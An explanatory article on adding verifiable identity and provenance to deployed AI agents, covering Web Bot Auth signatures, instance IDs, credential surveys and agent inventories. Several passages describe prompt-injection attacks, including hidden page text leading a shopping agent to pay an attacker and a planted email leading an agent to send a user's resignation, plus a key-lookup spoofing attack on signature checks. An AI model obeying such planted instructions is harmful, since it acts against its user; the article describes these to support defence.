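# Adding identity and provenance attestation to AI agents already in wide deployment

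## What an agent's identity is and what an attestation proves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as a browser or another program's interface. A system that opens an airline's website and books a seat is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions about flights is not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents also differ from ordinary software because they can work from an instruction that leaves most of the steps open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025. The rise continued in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects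 in history.

When ChatGPT visits a shop's website for a customer, its maker, OpenAI, is the *operator*, the company or person who runs the agent's software. The customer is the *principal*, on whose behalf the agent acts. The website is the *service*, which receives the request and has to decide whether to trust it. Most agents went into use without a way for the service to check who the operator and principal are. According to *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), none of the common frameworks for building agents gives an agent an identity that another organisation can verify. That hardly matters inside a single deployment, where every agent is trusted by default, but it does when a request arrives from outside.

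An *attestation* is a statement about an agent that a service can check, usually because it carries a digital signature. A *retrofit* adds such statements to agents that are already deployed.

### Four meanings of identity

Engineers use the word "identity" for at least four things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveys about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, distinguishes these meanings, and warns that confusing them produces solutions that do not fit the problem.

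| Meaning | What it refers to | What usually carries it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system: its weights, architecture and training history | A model card, or a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights | Until someone retrains it |
| Configured agent | One deployment: its standing instructions, persona and tools | An agent card, or a hash of the instructions | A session or a task |
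| Running process | One copy of the program, on one machine, now | A short-lived certificate or token | Often minutes or hours |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do | A token that records the permission | As long as the permission |

If an insurer's claims assistant and a shoe shop's agent run on the same licensed language model, they have the same identity at the model level because they share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output). A model is normally described by its model card, which lists training data and test results, but nothing in the card ties it cryptographically to the weights on the insurer's server.

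The configured agent is the model plus the insurer's instructions, tools and credentials. A *credential* is any data an agent presents to prove something, such as a key, token or certificate. The insurer can change any of these overnight and keep the assistant's name. Thousands of copies may run at once on a busy morning, and the third meaning applies to these individual copies. SPIFFE, a standard for issuing short-lived identities to running software, can distinguish the copies after checking such things as the cloud account and the exact program image. Otsuka and colleagues note that SPIFFE identifies the container but does not guarantee what the program inside will do next.

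Delegated authority differs from the other three because a model, an agent or a process can each hold it. A policyholder might allow the assistant to read one claim file. A token usually carries this permission under OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons. If the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, it should pass on a narrower permission than its own. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the policyholder.

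How much of this belongs in an agent's identity is unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks which data are essential, whether they should stay fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie an identity to hardware, software or an organisation.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and bearer tokens

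Most of the stronger proofs use a pair of matching numbers. The owner keeps one, the *private key*, secret and gives the other, the *public key*, to anyone who asks. The owner uses the private key to compute a *signature* for a message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that message, but not to produce a signature for a new one.

A toy version of RSA, an older signature scheme, shows the asymmetry between the two keys. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is the number 7. To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That remainder is the signature. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message to "5" on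 the way, the numbers would not match. Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

ChatGPT's cloud browser does the same thing in production. It is a *hosted agent*, one that runs on its operator's servers, and it signs its requests under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing automated web requests. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison recorded the signature data on a request from ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI's software had signed four parts of the request (the website's domain, the type of request, the path of the page, and OpenAI's own domain as the claimed signer), along with a creation time, an expiry time exactly one hour later, and a random value.

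OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, describes how a website checks the signature. The site, or the company that filters its traffic, fetches OpenAI's public key from a fixed address on the signer's domain and uses it to verify the request. If anyone has altered the path, the check fails. If someone who stole the request replays it the next day, the expiry time lets the site refuse it. The signature that Willison recorded did not cover the request body, which normally carries form text, so the check could not detect a change there.

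A passed check shows that somebody with OpenAI's private key signed this request within the past hour. That identifies the operator, but not which model ran, with which instructions, in which process or for which customer. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for many sites, lists the agent as verified in its *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, with OpenAI as operator and "intermediary" access, meaning that end users can control it. Recognising the traffic by its network address does not show these details either. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, an address list identifies a network that OpenAI operates, not a specific user.

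The website also needs a reason to believe that the public key is OpenAI's. A *certificate* provides one. It is a signed statement by a third party that a given public key belongs to a given name. Browsers and operating systems come with the public keys of dozens of these third parties, called certificate authorities. When the website fetches OpenAI's key over an encrypted connection, a certificate for the domain assures it that the key comes from whoever controls that domain, but not that whoever controls it is honest.

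Many deployed agents carry a weaker credential called a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. An ordinary API key, a string of characters that gives one program access to another, works the same way. Such keys "do not prove identity", according to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the agency's staff, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Theft is less of a risk if the token is bound to a private key and each use requires a fresh signature, because a thief who copies only the token cannot produce that signature.

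### A correctly identified agent can still do harm

To a service, an agent's identity covers which agent it is, who operates it and for whom it acts. Provenance covers the agent's origins, meaning its model, code and configuration. The two need different evidence. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, uses "attestation" only for proof that the system beneath a credential is intact, such as a measurement signed by a security chip. Authorisation is separate from both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed along. None of these proofs shows how the agent then behaves.

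An agent's attestations can all be true even when it is following an attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT's cloud browser to find a desk lamp and buy the cheapest one. One of the pages it opens contains instructions, in letters one pixel high, to pay the page's author. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. If the agent follows them, it opens a payment site and sends the attacker the money. OpenAI's software signs that request as it signs the others, and the payment site checks the signature against the public key and finds it valid. The request did come from OpenAI's agent, working for a real customer. The model may also be the one OpenAI declares, and the customer may have authorised purchases of that size.

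Attackers are already trying this. The security company Forcepoint found a public page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026). Google scanned archived copies of the public web and found that malicious instructions of this kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

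Planted text on a page is evidence of an attempted attack, but it does not show how often agents obey. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows that they sometimes do. In the company's own test, a user asked an agent working inside their browser for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version against such attacks, but says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

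A stronger credential would not have helped the lamp buyer. As Otsuka and colleagues argue, a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate right after the check, and provenance can show how an agent was built but cannot show why it acts as it does. Tighter authorisation, such as a cap on the sum or a payee fixed in advance, would have limited the loss.

Identity is still useful in such a case, mostly afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists three uses for it: letting the other party verify whom it is dealing with, attributing actions later, and stepping in when a system malfunctions. The payment site can tell OpenAI that one of its agents sent a fraudulent payment. But the signature data that Willison recorded doesn't identify the session, so OpenAI would have to search its own logs to find the hijacked one.

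### IDs for single instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each *instance* of an agent. An instance is one running copy or session, defined by a user and a history of interaction. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

An ID in this proposal has two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string that refers to the instance. In its simplest form, it joins a code for the system to a code for the session. The second is a set of attributes, which can be any information about the instance that helps others decide how to deal with it. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system), a link to a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this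 one or that it created. The last item is for cases such as a phone scam in which one agent starts many others and gives each a list of numbers to call. An investigator could follow the links between IDs from any one call back to the agent that started the others, and from there to its user.

A saved session that the user reopens should keep its old ID, since its past incidents are still relevant. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both answers, the two branches need separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor. If a customer trains a model further, the resulting model needs a new system code.

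A service can rely on an ID only if four conditions hold: the ID arrived unaltered, the named author wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the service trusts the author. An attack can violate each of the first three conditions, and Chan and colleagues call an ID *verifiable* if it resists all three kinds of attack.

- **Tampering.** Someone changes the ID on its way to the service, for example by deleting a past incident. The ordinary encryption of web connections already guards against this.
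- **ID spoofing.** Someone invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable operator. A digital signature defeats this, provided a trusted third party has confirmed whose key it is.
- **Instance spoofing.** Someone takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature on the ID is still valid, because the ID itself is real.

Instance spoofing is difficult to prevent because anyone who copies an ID that is only a signed string can use it, as with a bearer token. The defence is to bind the ID to each thing the instance sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that binds signed statements of origin to pictures and other media, as a model. In the ChatGPT example, OpenAI could include a session code among the signed parts of every request, and a thief who copied the code could not use it to sign a new request.

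An ID can be verifiable but inaccurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have passed every check while describing an older model. The fourth condition, trust in the author, is harder still to meet, and the 2024 paper sets it aside. A year later, Chan and colleagues cited the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

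IDs also put honest users' privacy at risk. Services that record IDs could track an agent from site to site, much as cookies are used to track a browser, and learn a good deal about its principal. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, above all where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services. In their scheme the operator assigns the IDs, which suits hosted agents but leaves a large gap for *self-run agents*, which users run on their own or rented machines. These users hold both the software and the keys, so they can attach an ID to whatever they like. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates, but leave the details to later work.

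### What a retrofit has to work with

In a retrofit, the agents, their keys and the services that accept them already exist, and all three keep working during the change. A designer starting from scratch can give every agent a key on its first day and have every service refuse unsigned requests.

Deployed agents often have no identity of their own. In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Other agents use a person's password or local user account, so the service's records show only the person. NIST expects consumer agents to be harder to fix than those inside companies, because a business that receives a request has little or no control over the agent's identity and may be unable to distinguish the agent from its user. NIST thinks people will keep giving agents their passwords unless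 the secure method is also easy.

Services' old names and rules for agents outlast the products they were written for. In late November 2026, OpenAI was telling site owners to admit its cloud browser under existing entries. The network company Akamai lists it as "ChatGPT Agent", Cloudflare's rule editor as "ChatGPT Operator", and the hosting company Vercel as "chatgpt-operator", though Operator was an earlier OpenAI product. Keeping the entries spares site owners from rewriting their rules, but it makes a rule's label poor evidence of which product the rule admits.

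*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for tying agents' credentials to hardware, argues that a scheme requiring every service to adopt a new protocol "will not be adopted". That may be too strong, since encrypted web connections became the norm without a central authority imposing them, though only gradually and under pressure from browsers and search engines. The design uses login systems that services already run. Where a service supports none of them, a broker obtains an old-style token, keeps it inaccessible to the model and records the action at a low level of assurance. The agent can keep working, but the service still receives a bearer token.

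## Finding out which agents are deployed and what they present

A retrofit starts with a list of the agents already running, what each one presents and who can change it. Few organisations have such a list. Postman, which makes tools for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), surveyed nearly 9,000 people, and under a quarter said that their organisation keeps a list of its agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). Okta, which sells login systems, surveyed more than 300 security chiefs for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*, and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were.

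### Four classes of deployed agent

It makes sense to sort the list by who can change the agent, because only that party can add an attestation to it.

An operator can use a single release to change what all its hosted agents present. OpenAI's cloud browser already signs its requests, but Muse, a personal agent that Meta runs in its cloud, does not. According to Maynard's Akamai post *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, Muse reaches websites through a built-in browser and gives an ordinary browser's name. It sends that name in the *User-Agent header*, a line of text in each web request that states which program sent it. Any program can put any name there. Instinct, another personal agent, keeps a cloud desktop for each user and logs in with the user's stored passwords and payment details.

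A company's own developers write some of its agents and usually give them an API key or a *service account* (a login created for a program instead of a person), either of which the company can replace. Employees assemble the others inside a project tracker, a sales system or an automation tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that some of these platforms give an agent its own account, but that the agent often runs on the permission or key of the employee who set it up. If the platform offers no separate account, the company cannot add one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of HubSpot and the business using it, neither of which fully controls the other's part.

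Browser agents on users' devices are harder to tell from people. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, acts from the user's internet address and in accounts the user is already logged in to. According to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a service "may see an ordinary logged-in customer". The browser's maker can release an update that makes the agent identify itself. Amazon gave Perplexity a reason to consider this when it threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

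Self-run agents, such as those built on OpenClaw, present whatever credentials their users give them, whether API keys, passwords or the login of the computer they run on. OpenClaw's developers can change the default in a new version, but users can keep the old version or edit the code. Some developers promote the lack of identification as a feature. Browser Use, an open-source project for agents that operate web pages, advertises that its agent gets past systems that block bots and browses "like a human".

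One product can fall into two classes. OpenAI's Dots are cloud agents that sign their requests, but they can also work through the customer's own computer, where they do not sign them. Maynard notes that OpenAI advises customers to try this route when a website blocks the cloud browser. A site that blocks the signed agent may therefore receive unsigned requests from the same agent. The inventory needs a separate line for each route an agent uses to reach services.

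### What 30 products presented at the end of 2025

The index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers started from 95 candidates and kept publicly available products that handle general tasks with little supervision and have either a large audience or a prominent developer. This left 12 chat assistants with tools, 13 platforms for business agents and 5 browser agents. The index excludes agents that companies build for internal use. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites and other public material, and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

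Four of the results bear on identity:

- Seven products published stable User-Agent names and internet address ranges, which a website can check.
- Six used names like that of the Chrome browser and home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's.
- For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI, either to its users or to third parties.
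- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

These counts measure different things and do not add up to 30. At least 17 products neither published names and addresses nor openly used those of an ordinary browser, so a website could not know in advance what to expect from them. The count of 21 is based on documentation, so some of those products may disclose more than their makers wrote down. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent.

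The count of one signer also covers only finished products, so it leaves out others who can sign. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare names two companies, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, that supply cloud browsers to other developers' agents and have joined its Web Bot Auth programme. Browserbase says it serves some of the largest AI applications. If such a supplier signs, its signature covers many agents at once, but the signature alone doesn't identify the company whose agent is using the browser, only the supplier.

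The 2025 edition is still the latest on the AI Agent Index website, so there is no later count by the same method. Among the products that arrived in 2026, Dots signs from the cloud, while Muse and Instinct don't identify themselves at all. Data from live websites suggest that agents still usually don't identify themselves. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs between July and September carried no verified disclosure of identity. The sites were in banking, gaming, technology and travel.

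Arkose has a commercial interest in a high figure because it uses this finding to sell a product. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) describes the product, which sorts sessions into legitimate agents that disclose themselves, legitimate agents that do not, and malicious agents. The 97.7% figure depends on how well Arkose can separate the last two groups. Even if Arkose made large errors there, most legitimate sessions would still lack proof of identity, unless it also missed many that carried it.

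### Surveys of the credentials in use

The figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, including the 45.6% on shared API keys, come from a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. According to Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 managers in the United States and Britain for Gravitee, but other accounts give more than 900 respondents.

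The 45.6% figure may also be narrower than it looks. The Nexus Guard's blog post *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, which credits the numbers to another company, describes the figure as the share of technical teams that use shared keys when one agent logs in to another. If that description is accurate, the figure does not cover how agents log in to databases or websites.

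Other surveys covered different questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance discloses that Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 leaders that the research firm EMA conducted for the security company Cequence. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed 107 companies in June 2026 and published the figure on sharing in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*.

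| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | Shared or borrowed credentials | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750, or more than 900 | 45.6% use shared keys, perhaps only between agents | 21.9% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Aembit | 228 | 43% use shared service accounts; 31% use a person's identity | 36% |
| Postman | Postman | Nearly 9,000 | About 30% use the same credentials as for any other program | About a third |
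| EMA | Cequence | 202 | 3% share or inherit credentials | 54.5% enforce them |
| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | 107 | 69% let at least some agents share | About a third, for every agent |

Differences in wording probably explain the gap between 3% and 69%. VentureBeat counted a company if any of its agents shared a key, whereas a leader who says the company enforces unique identities may be describing its policy. Baron's respondents could give several answers, and the percentages add up to well over 100%, so many companies evidently use several methods at once. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, for the identity company Strata, 44% used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents and 43% usernames and passwords, but the question did not separate current use from plans.

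These surveys all count organisations or teams, so they don't show what share of agents runs on a shared key. They do support the weaker conclusion that most companies have at least some agents without their own identity, which is enough to make the inventory necessary.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

Headlines report far more AI agent traffic on the web than the measurements support. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported from Cloudflare's data that agents made up 57.4% of web traffic and humans 42.6%. These figures add up to 100%, so the 57.4% must include search engines' crawlers, site monitors and all other automated visitors. FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) also attributes more than half of web requests to AI agents, but it quotes Cloudflare's chief executive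 as saying only that most traffic is "non-human". Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* accurately describes the same traffic as coming from bots.

The difference between crawlers and booking agents matters for a retrofit. An agent that books a table acts for a customer whose permission someone needs to check, whereas a crawler only collects pages for its operator. Chat assistants fall between the two, since they fetch pages to answer a user's question but change nothing on the site.

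Cequence measured this split on the websites it protects. Visits to sign in, book, buy, pay or manage an account made up 13% of visits by established agents in November 2026, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. The share rose partly because read-only visits fell by 73%, but visits involving these actions also grew by 240%. Muse acted on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days and accounted for 40% of all agent visits involving actions in that period. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate set of 281,627 agent visits, 85% of which involved only reading or comparing.

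Vendors' customers are not a representative sample of the web, and none of these figures measures the share of all traffic that comes from agents acting for users. The names agents give are also unreliable, because any bot can use them. Of the visits to Cequence's customers made under the names of Perplexity's agents, 63% were attempts to find exposed keys and configuration files, and these may not have come from Perplexity.

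### Taking the inventory inside an organisation

Someone has to own the job. Baron's respondents most often placed responsibility for agents' logins with security (28%), developers (21%) or IT (19%). Only 9% named an identity team, and another 9% had no clear owner. Since 63% agreed that teams describe agents inconsistently, the owner should first settle what counts as an agent. The search can then run in this order:

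1. List the platforms on which employees can build agents, and export the agents from each platform's administration page. Nudge Security, which monitors companies' use of online software, found a median of seven agents in organisations that had any, and more than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms.
2. Export the OAuth permissions from the company's email, file storage and customer records. Each shows that an employee once clicked "allow" for an outside tool.
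3. List the API keys and service accounts, and find out which program uses each. This may be the slowest step. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one.
4. Search employees' computers, code repositories and build systems for agents that run locally.
5. For each agent, write down the person responsible, the principal, the credential, the services it can reach, the date of last use and the party able to change it.
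6. Compare the list with the logs of the services. A key that appears in the logs but not on the list belongs to a program that nobody reported.

Even a careful search misses agents. A Cloud Security Alliance poll of 418 professionals, funded by the security company Token Security, found that 82% of organisations had agents they had not known about.

The usual tools do not find agents built on work platforms. These agents run on the platform's servers, so security software on employees' laptops does not detect them. They use their creators' logins, so no new account appears in the identity system. Data passes directly between cloud services, not through the company network, where a filter might catch it. Only the platform's records and the list of OAuth permissions are likely to reveal these agents.

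Inventories can also miss old agents, because people don't think to list agents they no longer use. Mascellino reports that abandoned trials keep their credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders surveyed by the security company Delinea had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. These agents are worth finding because attackers can steal their credentials. In 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

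Employees also hide agents or do not report them. In the Delinea survey, 76% admitted to bypassing approval at some point to use AI tools on work systems. Otsuka and colleagues argue that blocking unregistered agents makes this worse, because employees with a legitimate use move to channels the company does not log. An organisation will probably find more agents if it registers them first and decides on their access afterwards.

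NIST points out that local agents are difficult to keep on any central list. Counting agents by their keys also gives too low a number when agents share keys, since five agents that use one key are counted as one.

### Taking the inventory at a website

A website has to learn about agents from the requests it receives, because it cannot ask their owners. It often has the data already. Maynard reports that online shops and other commerce organisations on Akamai's network had placed more than 90% of AI bot activity in a monitor-only category.

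The site can first count this traffic separately for reading pages, logging in and paying. Within each group, it can sort requests by the evidence of identity they carry: a valid signature, an address in a range that the operator publishes, a name alone, or nothing. It should count requests with only a name separately, because names are the easiest evidence to fake. For requests with no evidence, the site can only estimate their source from behaviour. It should also list its existing rules for admitting agents and the product each rule was written for.

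Companies that filter web traffic have begun to sell parts of this inventory. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (November 2026) announced tools that show site owners which personal agents visit their sites. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) lists a separate traffic category for personal assistants and a request count for each agent. But the inventory goes out of date quickly. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and grows by about 50 a week.

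Counting agents by the names they present can overcount or undercount them. Pogorelec reports that 414,210 visits to one online marketplace appeared to come from an AI agent but were bots trying stolen passwords. At a telecom carrier, a real personal agent presented itself as a desktop browser, so a count by name would have missed it. Many customers may also share one hosted agent and look identical to the site, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of principals.

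A website can sort agents into these classes, but it cannot add attestations to them. Other parties have to do that, and which party depends on the agent's class.

| Class of agent | What it usually presents | Who can retrofit it | What one change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | A product name and published addresses, or an ordinary browser's name; in a few cases a signature | The operator | All customers' agents at once |
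| Agent written by an organisation | An API key or service account, often shared | The organisation's developers and identity team | One agent, or the group that shares a key |
| Agent built on a work platform | Its creator's permission or key | The platform's supplier, by offering separate accounts, and then the organisation, by using them | Each organisation that adopts the new accounts |
| Browser agent on a user's device | The user's browser name, internet address and logins | The browser's maker | Every device that installs the update |
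| Self-run agent | Whatever keys, passwords and names its user supplies | The user; the software's developers can change only the defaults | Copies whose users update and keep the new default |

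## Signing the web requests of hosted agents

Hosted agents are the easiest class to retrofit because one operator controls the servers that send all their requests. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all use Web Bot Auth for requests to websites, which needs no prior arrangement between the operator and the website.

In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) set out the current version of the protocol and explain why older kinds of evidence fall short. Internet addresses on rented cloud servers belong to the cloud company, so a published list of them does little to tie a request to the tenant. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. An operator could instead give every website a shared secret, but it would have to arrange this site by site and replace the secret everywhere after a leak.

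### One signed request, step by step

The operator first makes a key pair. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, specifies an Ed25519 key, which is much shorter than an RSA key. The operator then publishes the public key in a small file, the *key directory*, at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, a path the draft reserves for this purpose on every domain. The operator's software then adds three headers to each request it signs.

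Suppose a hosted agent is looking for a desk lamp that costs at most $40. The shop's domain is shop.example, and the agent's operator publishes its keys at agent.example. The request could look like this, with the long values shortened and one header broken over three lines:

```
GET /lamps?max=40 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
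    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="k7Qm2x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Vb93Lt...:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the address of the keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the operator's software signed, and Signature holds the resulting signature. One request can carry several signatures, so the label "sig1" marks which entries in the three headers belong together.

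In this example the software signed the request type (GET, which fetches a page), the shop's domain, the path of the page, and the Signature-Agent entry. The two times count seconds from the start of 1970. The signature dates from noon, Greenwich time, on 1 December 2026 and expires one minute later. The key identifier is a hash of the public key, so the operator cannot choose it freely. The tag marks the signature's purpose, so a website can discard signatures that the operator made for something else.

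The software writes these parts out as lines of text in a fixed format and signs that text:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /lamps
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (the list of signed parts);created=1796126400;expires=...
```

The last line repeats everything in Signature-Input after the label, so the signature also protects the times, the key identifier and the tag.

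When the request arrives, the shop's software checks it as follows:

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is "web-bot-auth". If it cannot parse the headers, it may reject the request as malformed.
2. It compares the creation and expiry times with its own clock.
3. It looks for a stored key that has this identifier and came from agent.example. If it has none, it fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection and stores a copy. The operator sets how long the copy stays valid, and in Meunier and Major's example this is one day.
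4. It rebuilds the lines of text from the request as it arrived and uses the public key to check the signature against them. If someone changed the path on the way, the rebuilt text differs and the check fails.
5. It records agent.example's key directory as the verified sender and applies whatever rule the shop has for it.

The shop can easily get the third step wrong by storing keys by identifier alone. An attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends a signed request naming that address, so the shop stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names agent.example in the header. The shop finds the stored key by its identifier, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to the operator of agent.example. That operator can't detect this, because the shop never fetches that operator's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require every lookup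 to use the address and the key together.

They also identify the sender by the address rather than the key. An operator can publish a new key beside the old one, switch to it and then delete the old one, and websites will still recognise the operator.

A website that checks a signature may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Treating undecided cases as forgeries would turn away genuine agents during every such outage, and treating them as genuine would admit anyone who gave a broken directory address. Meunier and Major recommend that, during a rollout, websites treat an undecided case as one signal among the others they already use.

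Even after verifying the signature, the shop can name the operator only if it already knows who owns the domain agent.example. As with ChatGPT's signature, none of the required fields identifies the instance, the principal, the model or the intention behind the request.

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a separate system for judging conduct, which continually checks whether known bots follow a site's crawling rules and its notices to slow down. The results help a site decide how far to trust an operator, but they can't show what a particular request is for.

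### Leaving the model and the website unchanged

The language model chooses which page to open, but the browser or another piece of the operator's software builds and signs the request. Requests must be signed before they are encrypted, so the signing belongs in the cloud browser itself or in a gateway that handles unencrypted requests. The operator can keep the private key there, where the model cannot access it, so that text planted on a web page cannot cause the model to reveal it.

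The website's own software can often stay as it is too, because many sites sit behind a *content delivery network*, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers receive visitors' requests first and pass them on. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, its servers fetch the operator's keys, check the signature and classify the request before the website receives it. The site's owner only chooses whether Akamai lets the request through, delays it, blocks it or sets it a challenge. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that most deployments check signatures at such a network, where one fetched key serves all the sites behind it.

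Sites without such a network can check signatures themselves, using public code available in several programming languages. This creates a new risk, because each signed request includes an address for the site's software to contact. An attacker could give the address of a machine on the site's internal network, or of a server that sends an endless file. Meunier and Major advise limiting the size and duration of each fetch and banning internal addresses.

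When the network and the website both check the signature, the website's check fails if the network rewrote the domain or path before forwarding the request. The text that the website rebuilds no longer matches the text that the operator signed, so the network has to send the website the result of its own check over a channel that the website trusts.

For urgent requests, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site respond at once, verify the signature before it expires, and penalise the sender's later requests if verification fails. This is reasonable for reading a page but not for making a payment, where the first request may do the damage.

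This approach fails for browser agents on users' devices. Comet's requests go to websites from the user's own internet address, so they don't pass through a server where Perplexity could sign them. Perplexity could put a private key in the browser, but then every user would have a copy, and anyone who extracted it could sign another program's requests as Comet's. A separate key for each device would prevent that, but it would let websites track a person from site to site. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to an individual for this reason. Perplexity could instead route all of the browser's traffic through its own servers, but it would then have to decrypt everything its users do online, including their banking.

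Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) similarly argues that signatures suit known crawlers that want to identify themselves, and treats new programs that don't behave like traditional browsers as a separate problem.

Someone who runs an agent on their own machine is slightly better off, because they can register a domain, publish a key there and sign the agent's requests. A website can check the signature exactly as it checks OpenAI's. But the website's operator will not know the domain and has no particular reason to trust it, and the domain gives sites a permanent identifier they can use to track the user.

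### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before a standards group adopted it. According to Rijo, Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and began using it in its programme for verified bots that July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, approved a working group in October 2025. The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 and may still change the protocol.

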